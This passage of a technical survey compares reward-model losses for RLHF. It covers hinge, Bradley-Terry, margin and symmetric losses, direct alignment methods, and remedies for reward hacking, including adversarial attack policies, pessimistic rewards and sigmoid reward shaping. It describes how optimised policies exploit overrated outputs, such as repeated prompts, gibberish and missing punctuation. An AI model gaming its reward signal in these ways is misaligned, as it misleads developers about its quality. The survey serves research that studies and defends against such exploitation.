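The hinge and Bradley-Terry losses differ by only 0.5 points, and the temperature result suggests that this gap means little. Dividing d by T changes the scale of the rewards but not the ranking that the loss favours, so a network that can rescale its rewards could produce the same ranking with or without the temperature. The Chat score still fell by 1.5 points with the temperature, almost as much as the 1.7-point fall with the hinge. The paper gives one score per loss, with no measure of the variation between training runs.

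Changes to the data mattered at least as much as the choice of loss. About 5,000 of the training prompts may have overlapped with the test. When Liu and colleagues removed the affected pairs and retrained the Bradley-Terry model, its average score rose by 0.5 points to 94.3. The same language model averaged 88.1 when trained on an older collection of 700,000 pairs.

The data also made some differences between the losses hard to see. For about 73% of the pairs, another reward model had scored five responses, with the highest-scoring used as the preferred output and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. One model's scores don't conflict the way a group of annotators' judgments do, so these pairs rarely tested how each loss handles disagreement. Each pair had only one rejected output, so the data never tested how the hinge loss selects the strongest of several competitors. Liu and colleagues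 also didn't train a policy for this comparison. They held back a later model that scored 96.3 because they couldn't tell whether its score reflected a better reward signal or overfitting to the benchmark.

### Margins that depend on the strength of a preference

For Llama 2, Meta used annotators' grades of how much better one response is to set a margin inside the Bradley-Terry loss:

−log sigmoid(d − m).

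Afsharrad and colleagues give one set of margins that Meta tried: 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". When the lead reaches the margin m, the gradient of this loss is still half its maximum size, and it never falls to zero as the hinge's does.

The margin also increases the reward scale. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer output A to output B, and every judgement carries the same margin, whichever output it favours. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives these reward differences. The last column assumes that the reference policy produces only A and B, equally often.

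| Margin m | Best reward difference | Share of A at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.78 | 86% |
| 2 | 2.71 | 94% |
| 3 | 3.70 | 98% |

With a margin, the optimised policy favours A more strongly than the annotators do. The effect is probably smaller in real data, because when two annotators disagree about which response is better, they rarely both call the difference significant.

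*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta found the margin could make its helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs whose responses were easy to tell apart. Higher accuracy means the reward model ranked more pairs correctly, but it doesn't show how the larger reward scale affected the policy.

Grades can enter the loss in other ways. The HelpSteer2 project multiplied the Bradley-Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the grade. If every judgement of a pair has the same grade, this weight doesn't change the reward difference that minimises the loss. Another method treats the grade as a probability, such as 95% for the strongest preference and 65% for the weakest. The best differences are then log(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9, and log(0.65 / 0.35), or about 0.6, even when all annotators agree. These soft labels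 limit the reward scale, while the Llama 2 margin raises it.

Afsharrad and colleagues compared these three methods with losses that learn the boundaries between grades. Their likelihood loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded grade. Their all-threshold loss sums a penalty over every boundary, and the penalty is large where the reward difference falls on the wrong side. Suppose the boundaries are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5, and the annotator's grade covers differences from 1.5 to 2.5. If the reward difference is 0, the likelihood loss is 2.2 and the all-threshold loss is 3.5. At a difference of −3, a confident mistake, the losses are 5.0 and 13.3, so the all-threshold loss penalizes severe errors much more heavily.

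Each penalty in the all-threshold loss has the logistic shape of the Bradley-Terry loss, so comparing it with the likelihood loss doesn't test a hinge, although Afsharrad and colleagues describe it as margin-based. They trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two sets of graded human comparisons. The table gives average RewardBench accuracy. "Symmetric" means the boundaries for preferring A mirror those for preferring B.

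| Data and model | Llama 2 margin | Weighted | Soft labels | Likelihood, symmetric | Likelihood | All-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 76.5 | 76.4 |
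| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 | 68.5 | 67.4 |

The symmetric likelihood loss came first in three of the six rows, and the paper recommends it. The last two columns compare likelihood and all-threshold losses more cleanly, because neither uses mirrored boundaries. In those columns, the all-threshold loss did better with all three models on HelpSteer2, and the likelihood loss did better with all three on HelpSteer3. Results on a second benchmark, RM-Bench, split the same way, so a developer who had tried only one dataset would have confidently chosen the loss that did worse on the other.

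Learning the boundaries during training did make the size of the reward differences match the annotators' grades more closely. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the symmetric likelihood model predicted the grade to within one level 72.5% of the time. A Llama 2 margin model did so 48.7% of the time, even after the researchers fitted boundaries to its finished rewards. The improvement might affect exploitation under a KL penalty, but the experiments tested only the reward models.

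### A margin from the reward model's own confidence

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, avoid the need for grades. They train reward models for chatbots that play characters, such as people from films and novels. Their reward model keeps its ability to generate text, so it can compute how probable each response is. The margin is

m = log p(preferred) − log p(rejected),

where p is the probability that the reward model gives a response as a text generator. If it finds the preferred response much more probable, the loss demands a larger lead. If it finds the rejected response more probable, m is negative, and the loss pushes less on a label that may be wrong. The training also includes a small text-generation loss, which keeps these probabilities meaningful.

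The researchers built their reward models from Qwen2.5-7B and measured how often each one agreed with human preferences. Half of those preferences involved characters from the training data, and half involved new characters.

| Training | Consistency with the character's knowledge | Attractiveness of the character |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 56.5% | 55.1% |
| With the margin | 65.0% | 61.5% |
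| With the margin and text-generation loss | 68.6% | 66.4% |
| With both, and extra machine-selected pairs | 69.4% | 68.2% |

The paper's abstract reports a 13% improvement over Bradley-Terry, but that figure comes from comparing the last row with the first. The margin alone accounts for 8.5 and 6.4 percentage points. The Bradley-Terry models were also a weak baseline, with 50.8% and 52.0% agreement on new characters, barely better than guessing.

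Fang and colleagues then used each reward model to label pairs of responses and trained policies on those pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). On CharacterEval, a Chinese role-playing benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 3.25 before this training, 3.26 with labels from the Bradley-Terry reward model, and 3.58 with labels from the reward model that used the margin and text-generation loss. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the scores were 3.31, 3.51 and 3.73. On a second benchmark, judged by GPT-4o, the smaller model's Chinese score fell from 3.87 to 3.76 with Bradley-Terry labels and stayed at 3.87 with labels from the other reward model.

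Here a change to the reward model's training did change the policy. But the change included the text-generation loss, so the effect can't be attributed to the margin alone. The policies also learned from a fixed set of labelled responses, so they had little opportunity to find errors in the reward model. The scores with Bradley-Terry labels could be lower simply because the reward model's accuracy was close to chance.

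### Losses for wrong labels

A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(d) + ℓ(−d) equals the same constant K for every lead d. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use such losses because they cancel the effect of randomly reversed labels. If a fraction ε of the labels are reversed, the average loss at lead d is

(1 − ε) ℓ(d) + ε ℓ(−d) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(d) + εK.

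As long as ε is below one half, wrong labels only scale the loss down and add a constant, so the same rewards minimise it. This isn't true of the Bradley-Terry loss, for which ℓ(−d) = ℓ(d) + d, so wrong labels add ε × d to the average loss and penalise large leads in the correct direction.

The result also covers one-sided mistakes, such as those of an annotator who favours one company's model regardless of quality. Swapping the two outputs in a pair and reversing the label leaves the information unchanged, so only the overall error rate matters. If output B is better in 20% of pairs and the annotator mislabels half of those and no others, the overall error rate is 10%.

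Nishimori and colleagues tested five losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher reward. They drew 10,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry model, reversed some of them, and measured how often each trained reward model identified the larger digit. The results are averages over five runs.

| Loss | Formula | No labels reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
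| Bradley-Terry | log(1 + e^(−d)) | 89.8 | 80.8 | 73.9 | 66.2 | 58.3 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − d) | 89.4 | 81.2 | 74.5 | 66.5 | 57.6 |
| Unhinged (symmetric) | 1 − d | 77.7 | 76.9 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 61.6 |
| Ramp (symmetric) | max(0, min(1, (1 − d) / 2)) | 92.2 | 89.9 | 86.8 | 82.2 | 70.8 |
| Sigmoid (symmetric) | 1 / (1 + e^d) | 91.2 | 88.9 | 85.6 | 80.9 | 68.8 |

The hinge and Bradley-Terry losses stayed within 0.7 points of each other at every noise level. The ramp and sigmoid losses did much better, and led even when the researchers reversed no labels. This may be because some labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model are already wrong. The ramp and sigmoid losses level off for badly misranked pairs, so a mislabelled pair with a large reward difference has little influence on training.

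A loss can resist bad labels without limiting the reward scale. When A beats B in 900 of 1,000 comparisons, as in the earlier example, the Bradley-Terry loss sets A's lead to 2.2. The average sigmoid loss keeps falling as A's lead grows, so no finite lead minimizes it. The ramp loss is flat beyond 1, so training that starts from equal rewards stops there. A developer who chose the sigmoid loss for its resistance to bad labels would lose the limit that disagreement puts on rewards under the Bradley-Terry loss, and would need to control the scale separately.

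Nishimori and colleagues also prove that if a reward model ranks all outputs correctly, the optimal policy under a KL penalty has a higher true reward than the reference policy, because the multiplier exp(r / β) moves probability from worse outputs to better ones. They argue that minimising any loss from a broad class, which includes the hinge, produces such a ranking when the comparisons cover every pair of outputs. This argument holds only if a single set of rewards at the minimum scores the better output higher in every pair. The pairwise hinge can fail to meet this condition, as it did when it tied A with B although 45%, 40% and 15% of annotators chose A, B and C. Real comparisons also never cover every pair, as the argument requires.

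### Policies that act as their own reward models

Direct alignment methods skip the separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty gives the reward as

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The last term is the same for every output, so it cancels in a comparison of two outputs. A developer can therefore put β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) into a preference loss as the reward and train the policy directly. DPO does this with the Bradley-Terry loss, IPO with a squared loss and SLiC with a hinge loss.

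With these methods, the shape of the loss determines how far the policy moves, because a lead of d multiplies the odds of the preferred output over the rejected one by exp(d / β). The table shows all three shapes applied to the same reward, with a target lead of 1.

| Lead | Change in odds at β = 0.1 | DPO's push | IPO's push | SLiC's push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.50 wider | 2 wider | 1 wider |
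| 0.5 | 148 times | 0.38 wider | 1 wider | 1 wider |
| 1 | 22,000 times | 0.27 wider | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 485 million times | 0.12 wider | 2 narrower | 0 |

Of the three losses, only IPO reduces the preferred output's lead over the rejected one when that lead grows too large. Training on pairs doesn't determine where the probability taken from rejected outputs goes, and some of it can go to outputs that appear in no pair.

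Chittepu and colleagues tested several margins in DPO. In their own method, an annotator judges which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, the policy's current lead of C over D becomes the margin for A over B. Suppose A leads B by 1.5 and C leads D by 2. The margin is 2, and the gradient on A's lead has size sigmoid(2 − 1.5), or 0.62, compared with 0.18 in ordinary DPO. The loss treats the margin as a fixed number during each update, because otherwise training could lower the loss by reversing the preference for C over D. The researchers also capped the margins because training was unstable without a cap.

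They trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, a set of responses scored by language models, and used those scores to simulate the annotator. One version compared each preference with two weaker ones, so every preference appeared equally often. Another compared random pairs of preferences, so strong preferences received more training. The gold judge was UltraRM, a larger reward model, and the win rates are against ordinary DPO. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a separate benchmark that adjusts win rates for response length.

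| Loss | Accuracy on test pairs | Win rate, UltraRM | Win rate, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | – | 11.7% |
| DPO with a margin of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| DPO with margins from the scores | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| DPO weighted by the scores | 72.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Compared preferences, equal numbers | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Compared preferences, random pairs | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

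The policy with the lowest accuracy wrote the best responses by both measures. The policy with 80% accuracy had learned many weak preferences correctly but got more of the strong ones wrong, and Chittepu and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to noise in the weak ones. The same mismatch appeared when GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences in a set of 5,000 pairs. In that experiment, the weighted loss had the highest accuracy (64.0%) and the lowest UltraRM win rate (50.7%). Choosing a loss by accuracy would have missed the best policy in both experiments.

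The fixed margin of 1 changed the UltraRM win rate but did not change the accuracy or the AlpacaEval result. UltraRM was also trained on UltraFeedback, so it may share errors with the policies, and part of the 54.9% win rate may come from exploiting those errors. Some of the differences could also arise because the policies moved different distances from the reference policy, since a larger margin at a given β requires the policy to move further.

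Nishimori and colleagues trained policies with their symmetric losses, again using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4o-mini compared the policies' responses with reference responses from the dataset. On UltraFeedback, DPO won 60.3% of comparisons with the original labels and 55.5% with 40% of them reversed, while the sigmoid loss won 63.3% and 60.7%. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, DPO fell from 84.5% to 79.6%, and the sigmoid loss from 85.8% to 82.1%. These percentages are averages over ten rounds of generating responses, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The researchers did not test a hinge policy, although the digit experiment had included a hinge reward model.

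### When two objectives are the same

Some new preference losses are old ones in a different notation. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) describes a procedure for checking this. The procedure breaks each objective into three operations on the margin between two outputs (adding a score for each output, multiplying by a weight and applying a loss function), then reduces the result to a standard form. Of 33 methods, it places DPO and nine others in one class and IPO and SLiC in separate classes, so switching from DPO to IPO or SLiC changes the objective.

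Membership of the same class guarantees the same order of outputs and the same best decision, but not rewards of the same size. For example, DPO is in the same class as cDPO, a variant that treats every label as wrong with a fixed probability. If that probability is 10% and all annotators agree, cDPO's best lead is log 9, or 2.2, while DPO has no finite best lead. In Nishimori and colleagues' test on UltraFeedback with 30% of labels reversed, DPO won 57.0% of comparisons and cDPO 55.4%. The paper also applies the procedure's rules loosely. They require a monotonic loss function, but the paper reduces IPO's squared loss to a standard form even though that loss turns upwards beyond its target.

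Gaikwad shows that GRPO, a reinforcement learning method DeepSeek used to train R1, differs from all of these. GRPO samples a group of outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If three outputs have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the results are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Doubling the rewards doesn't change these results, so a difference in overall reward scale between two losses mostly disappears, but errors in the highest rewards still affect training. If an overrated output with a reward of 5 replaces the one with 0, the result for the output with a reward of 2 drops from 1.22 to −0.39, and training makes that output less likely even though its reward was correct.

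### Removing the reference policy

Results from fixed preference pairs can fail to carry over to reinforcement learning. SimPO is a direct alignment method that uses the policy's average log-probability per token as the reward, with no reference policy, and adds a fixed margin to the logistic loss. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) shows that SimPO's reward, apart from the averaging and the margin, follows from an objective that replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. The optimal policy under this objective is proportional to exp(r(y) / α), where α sets the size of the bonus.

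This formula does not include how often the reference policy produced an output. In the earlier example with six outputs, a KL penalty with β = 1 limited the overrated output F to 36% of the optimised policy's outputs. With an entropy bonus and α = 1, F would make up 92%, even if the reference policy had almost never produced it.

Çağatan and Akgün compared the two objectives in reinforcement learning, using Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With the entropy bonus, models of all three sizes soon overoptimised at a learning rate that worked well with a KL penalty. The 1-billion-parameter model trained stably at a tenth of the original rate, but it did equally well with the bonus set to zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not improve on its starting point even at a twentieth of the original rate. The 6.9-billion-parameter model behaved more like the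 smallest one. Each setting had only one run, so this uneven pattern across sizes may be due to chance.

SimPO may work because its fixed dataset and margin limit how far the policy moves. Neither limit exists once the policy generates its own outputs, so SimPO's results may not carry over to that setting. The same caution applies to the DPO experiments with adaptive margins and symmetric losses.

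### The comparisons side by side

None of these seven works used reinforcement learning to train policies against both a reward model trained with a hinge loss and one trained with a likelihood loss. Fang and colleagues came closest to directly testing how a reward model's loss affects a policy, but they compared two versions of the Bradley-Terry loss.

| Study | Losses or objectives | Measure | Policy tested? | Result |
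|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Eight losses on pairs | RewardBench accuracy | No | Bradley-Terry 93.8, hinge 93.3, separate cross-entropy 87.6 |
| Afsharrad and colleagues | Likelihood and all-threshold losses for graded preferences | Accuracy on two benchmarks | No | All-threshold ahead on HelpSteer2, likelihood ahead on HelpSteer3 |
| Fang and colleagues | Bradley-Terry with and without a confidence margin | Agreement with people, role-playing scores | Yes, with DPO | Agreement up 6 to 9 points from the margin alone; better policies with the margin and text-generation loss |
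| Nishimori and colleagues | Bradley-Terry, hinge and three symmetric losses | Accuracy on digits | No | Hinge and Bradley-Terry nearly equal; ramp and sigmoid best |
| Nishimori and colleagues | DPO, its variants and two symmetric losses | Win rate, GPT-4o-mini | Yes, direct alignment | Sigmoid ahead of DPO, by more with noisy labels |
| Chittepu and colleagues | DPO with six treatments of margins | Accuracy, win rates | Yes, direct alignment | Highest accuracy did not give the best policy |
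| Çağatan and Akgün | KL penalty and entropy bonus | Win rate, GPT-4o-mini | Yes, reinforcement learning | Entropy bonus did not prevent overoptimisation |
| Gaikwad | 33 preference objectives | Algebraic equivalence | No | DPO, IPO and SLiC are three different objectives |

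## Correcting the reward where a policy exploits it

An exploited output usually keeps its high score because training never pushed that score down. Changing the loss function won't fix this if the output is still missing from the training comparisons, so the most direct remedy is to add it to them.

### Labelling what the optimised policy writes

The usual loop has four steps:

1. Train a policy against the current reward model, keeping the reward model frozen.
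2. Collect the policy's outputs, especially its highest-scoring ones, and pair them with ordinary outputs from the reference policy.
3. Ask annotators which output in each pair is better.
4. Add these pairs to the earlier data, retrain the reward model and go back to step 1.

Output F from the earlier example is a bad answer with a reward of 5, while the preferred output has a reward of 2. Once annotators have rejected F for the preferred output, the Bradley-Terry loss on that pair is 3.05 and pushes F's reward down with a force of 0.953. The hinge would push with a force of 1, and the full likelihood loss over all six outputs with a force of 0.918. The three forces are now nearly the same because the policy has already found the strongest competitor. A developer can therefore keep the Bradley-Terry formula and still get the main benefit of a margin loss, which is correcting the wrong answer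 with the highest score.

If F had been an excellent answer that the reference policy rarely produced, the annotators would have preferred it, and training would have kept its reward high.

Each round requires training a policy and collecting new judgements, and it corrects only the faults that this round's policy exploited. The next policy may exploit others. No round corrects faults that annotators themselves reward, such as the copying in Ziegler and colleagues' summarization experiment.

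### Replacing the annotators with a second reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automate both the search and the labelling. They train an attack policy by reinforcement learning to find outputs that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. If an output's target score r₁ is above the reference policy's average for that prompt, the attack policy earns

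r₁(y) − λ r₂(y),

where r₂ is the second model's score. Otherwise it earns less than any successful attack would. The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ, so most of the attack's reward comes from a low second score. The structured hinge searches for the output with the highest total of reward and cost, and here the second model's low score plays the part of the cost.

A filter then keeps only the outputs that score above the threshold and whose r₁ − λr₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary outputs. Each of these becomes the rejected response in a new pair, with an above-average output from the reference policy as the preferred response. The researchers add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and retrain the reward model from scratch with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. After two rounds of this process, the attack no longer worked.

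No person checks these labels, so the method depends on disagreement between reward models being a sign of low quality. Bukharin and colleagues tested this with a gold judge. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05 among ordinary outputs and −0.70 among the attack policy's outputs, so disagreement is mostly noise unless it is extreme.

The attack also worked on three large public reward models. Human judges agreed that the attacking output was worse in 100% of pairs for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter one. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one to responses without punctuation. Attacks found on one model rarely worked on the others, so a developer needs to run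 the search again for each reward model. If 17% of the attacks on a model produce outputs that aren't worse, some of the new pairs will have wrong labels.

When the researchers trained policies on human preference data, the method kept the policy better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as an ordinary reward model did. In the experiments with a gold judge, the method only slightly improved the best policy reached during training, so it mainly delays the decline. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, too little to reveal the difference in stability.

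The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Adding more than about 1,000 attack outputs made the final policy worse, probably because the outputs resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them. The method also can't find outputs that both reward models overrate.

### Training on altered texts

A cheaper source of competitors is the existing data. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, study reward models together with search models that score documents, since an attack on any of them succeeds by raising the score of a text that should rank lower. During training, they make a small change to each response, such as misspelling a word, swapping a token or inserting an unrelated sentence, and add the penalty

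max(0, r(altered) − r(original))²

to the usual Bradley-Terry loss. This is a squared hinge with a margin of zero. It does nothing unless the altered text scores higher than the original. They combine it with a second method that shifts the numerical representations of the tokens in the direction that most increases the loss, and trains on the result.

In tests of the models, an attacker could make up to 512 successive edits to a rejected response, and the measure was how often the edited response scored higher than the preferred one. For inserted sentences, the measure was how often the score of a good response increased at all.

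| Attack | Ordinary reward model | With combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Character and word edits | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Token swaps guided by the model's gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Plausible swaps suggested by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserted sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% |

Training helped least against the most natural-looking edits, although these took more steps to succeed than before. Tamber and colleagues stress that no method gave perfect robustness against any of the attacks.

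They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against each reward model and had a language model judge the responses. These results are for the stronger version of the combined training with a KL coefficient of 0.01. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Policy | Compared with | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the robust reward model | Unoptimised model | 57.7% | 37.3% |
| Trained on the ordinary reward model | Unoptimised model | 55.5% | 39.2% |
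| Trained on the robust reward model | Policy trained on the ordinary one | 46.5% | 42.5% |

Most of the 20-point lead over the unoptimised model comes from RLHF itself, since the ordinary reward model gives a 16-point lead. In the direct comparison, the benefit of robustness was 4 points, which was statistically significant. The policies trained on the robust reward models also stayed closer to the reference policy.

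The stronger version had a higher loss on held-out preference pairs than the ordinary reward model but produced a better policy. A developer choosing between them by held-out loss would have rejected the stronger version.

The altered texts come from the dataset rather than from a policy, so this training covers near misses but not an output like F, which may resemble nothing in the data.

### Lowering high scores without labels

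If new judgements are too expensive, a developer can search for high-scoring outputs and lower their scores without checking whether they are good. Engineers who design proteins, materials or robots face a similar problem. They fit a network to a fixed table of past designs and their measured results, then search for the design with the highest predicted result. The search tends to find designs whose results the network overestimates.

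Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, add a penalty for this to the training loss:

½ × average of (f(x) − y)² + α × (average f over found designs − average f over past designs).

Here f(x) is the predicted result for design x, and y is the measured result. Training obtains the found designs by starting from past designs and taking 50 steps of gradient ascent, each of which changes the design in the direction that raises f fastest. The penalty pushes down the predictions for the found designs and pushes up those for the past designs. It resembles the perceptron loss, which is the highest reward of any output minus the reward of the preferred output.

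The final search for a new design also takes 50 steps, so it stays within the region that training corrected. This meets LeCun and colleagues' condition that the final search should be no stronger than the search used in training.

The method had an average normalised score of 0.985 on seven design tasks. The next best result was 0.852, from gradient ascent on the mean prediction of several networks, while gradient ascent on an ordinary network scored 0.750. But ordinary gradient ascent did better at designing short DNA sequences that bind to a protein, scoring 0.977 against the method's 0.945.

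Conservative Q-learning applies the likelihood version of the same idea to reinforcement learning from a fixed record of past decisions. A Q-value, Q(s, a), predicts the total future reward of taking action a in situation s. Kumar and colleagues introduced the method in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Its penalty is

log Σ exp(Q(s, a)) − Q(s, recorded action),

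with the sum over all possible actions. If Q-values are rewards and the recorded action is the preferred output, this is exactly the likelihood loss. As the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out, the largest value dominates the sum, so the penalty tends to lower whichever action currently has the highest value. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, the learned values underestimate the policy's true value.

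Estimating the sum is harder when there are many possible actions. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes the standard approximation, which samples 10 actions from each of three distributions. It reports better performance with 50. Kumar and colleagues found that a variant without the log-sum-exp could be more stable when there were many dimensions, because the sampled estimate varied so much. The space of possible texts is far larger than the action space of a simulated robot.

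In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) avoid the sum by using best-of-n as the search. At each training step, they draw 64 outputs for a prompt, lower the reward of the one with the highest current reward, and raise the reward of an output from the reference policy. This penalty has a weight of 0.1 relative to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps the reward model consistent with the annotators' choices.

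The researchers trained summarisation policies with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and measured how often a language model chose the policies' summaries over ones written by people.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

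The pessimistic reward model prevented the collapse without a KL penalty. But its best result was only 0.6 points above that of an ordinary reward model with the penalty, so on this task it was more another way to prevent the collapse than a way to get a better policy. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, the researchers could use the true reward. The pessimistic model had a clearer advantage there, scoring 98.3 against 91.8 for the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty.

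The search used in training was also much weaker than the policy's. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of only 3.2 from the model being sampled, while the final policy had reached a KL divergence of 114 from the reference policy. Training can't have corrected most of the outputs this policy could produce, so the protection must have come from the network generalizing its corrections to similar texts. That worked here, but it may not work on another task or in a longer run.

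### When the new output is good

A penalty that doesn't use labels applies equally to an excellent new answer and an exploit. Suppose annotators compare a new output with a reference output, and let d be the new output's reward minus the reference output's. With a weight of 0.1, a penalty on the strongest competitor adds 0.1 × max(0, d) to the average Bradley-Terry loss, and a log-sum-exp penalty adds 0.1 × log(1 + e^d). The table gives the value of d that minimizes the total loss.

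| Annotators who prefer the new output | Bradley-Terry alone | With strongest-competitor penalty | With log-sum-exp penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.39 | 1.50 |
| 100% | No limit | 2.20 | 2.30 |
| No comparisons | Undetermined | 0 or lower | Falls without limit |

Where annotators have compared the output, both penalties shrink its lead by a similar amount. In the last row, the penalties differ in the same way as the hinge and likelihood losses. The strongest-competitor penalty stops once the new output's score is level with the reference output's, while the log-sum-exp penalty keeps lowering it. Under either penalty, an output can score above the reference only if there is evidence in its favour, which in a real network can come from comparisons of similar outputs.

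The weight of the penalty determines how much evidence a new output needs to receive a higher reward than the reference output. At 0.5, the strongest-competitor penalty would give every new output the same reward as the reference, even one that every annotator preferred. Trabucco and colleagues describe this extreme for their own method, where too large an α stops the search from leaving the past designs. Since the right α depends on the scale of the predictions, they instead limit how far the average prediction for found designs may exceed the average for past designs.

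Conservative Q-learning has the same difficulty. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states that, ignoring approximation error, the method underestimates a policy's value by an amount equal to

Σ (π(a) − π_data(a))² / π_data(a),

where π_data is the policy that produced the record. If a policy takes one of two actions half the time, this comes to 0.33 when the record contains that action 25% of the time and 24.3 when it contains it 1% of the time. The formula doesn't include the action's quality. On two simulated walking tasks, performance fell as the share of random behaviour in the data rose, which is when a good policy most needs to differ from the record.

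Xu and colleagues' results also suggest this problem. Adding a KL penalty to the pessimistic reward lowered the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%, probably because the two forms of caution together ruled out good summaries. A developer who uses such a penalty should therefore have annotators check a sample of the outputs it penalizes most.

### Limiting what a very high score can earn

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and transform its scores before the policy sees them. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the reward r with

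sigmoid(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reward of a reference output for the same prompt. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that the policy's output beats the reference output, so the policy can earn at most 1. They average over ten reference outputs by default, but found that one was enough. Leaving out r_ref worked much worse.

The next table applies this to the six-output example, with a middling output of reward 1 as the reference.

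| Score used | β | Share of the preferred output | Share of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 36% | 36% |
| Reward | 0.5 | 5% | 94% |
| Sigmoid | 0.1 | 55% | 34% |
| Sigmoid | 0.05 | 12% | 88% |

When the policies with and without the sigmoid produce F about equally often, the one with the sigmoid produces the preferred output much more often. This is because the sigmoid shrinks F's lead over the preferred output from 3 points to 0.25, but shrinks the preferred output's lead over the middling ones far less. F still has the highest score, so the policy still produces mostly F if β is low enough. Best-of-n would choose the same outputs as before.

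Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO, using nine ways of handling the reward or the reward model. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the starting model scores 50%. "Best checkpoint" is the checkpoint with the highest win rate on the researchers' own test set.

| Method | After one pass through the data | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
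| Ordinary reward | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipping to one standard deviation around a running mean | 0% | 70.6% |
| Squared penalty on rewards during reward-model training | 0% | 69.4% |
| Averaging the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Rescaling by the lowest and highest rewards so far | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 69.4% |

Training with the sigmoid didn't produce a better policy than the best one from the ordinary reward, but it kept the policy near that level for longer, including through a second pass in which weight averaging and rescaling failed. This gives a developer more time to stop training, which is valuable when judging every checkpoint is too expensive. Fu and colleagues still expect the policy to exploit the reward if training goes on long enough.

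Clipping may have failed because its limits follow the running mean and so rise with the policy's rewards, whereas the sigmoid's limit stays fixed relative to the reference output.

Part of the sigmoid's benefit may be specific to PPO. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and very large rewards make this prediction unstable. The researchers also tried GRPO, which has no critic and rescales the rewards within each group of outputs. With GRPO, they saw no exploitation even with the ordinary reward, and the sigmoid helped only slightly.

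Other developers limit the rewards while training the reward model. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, combine two such terms in a loss that, written as a quantity to minimise, is

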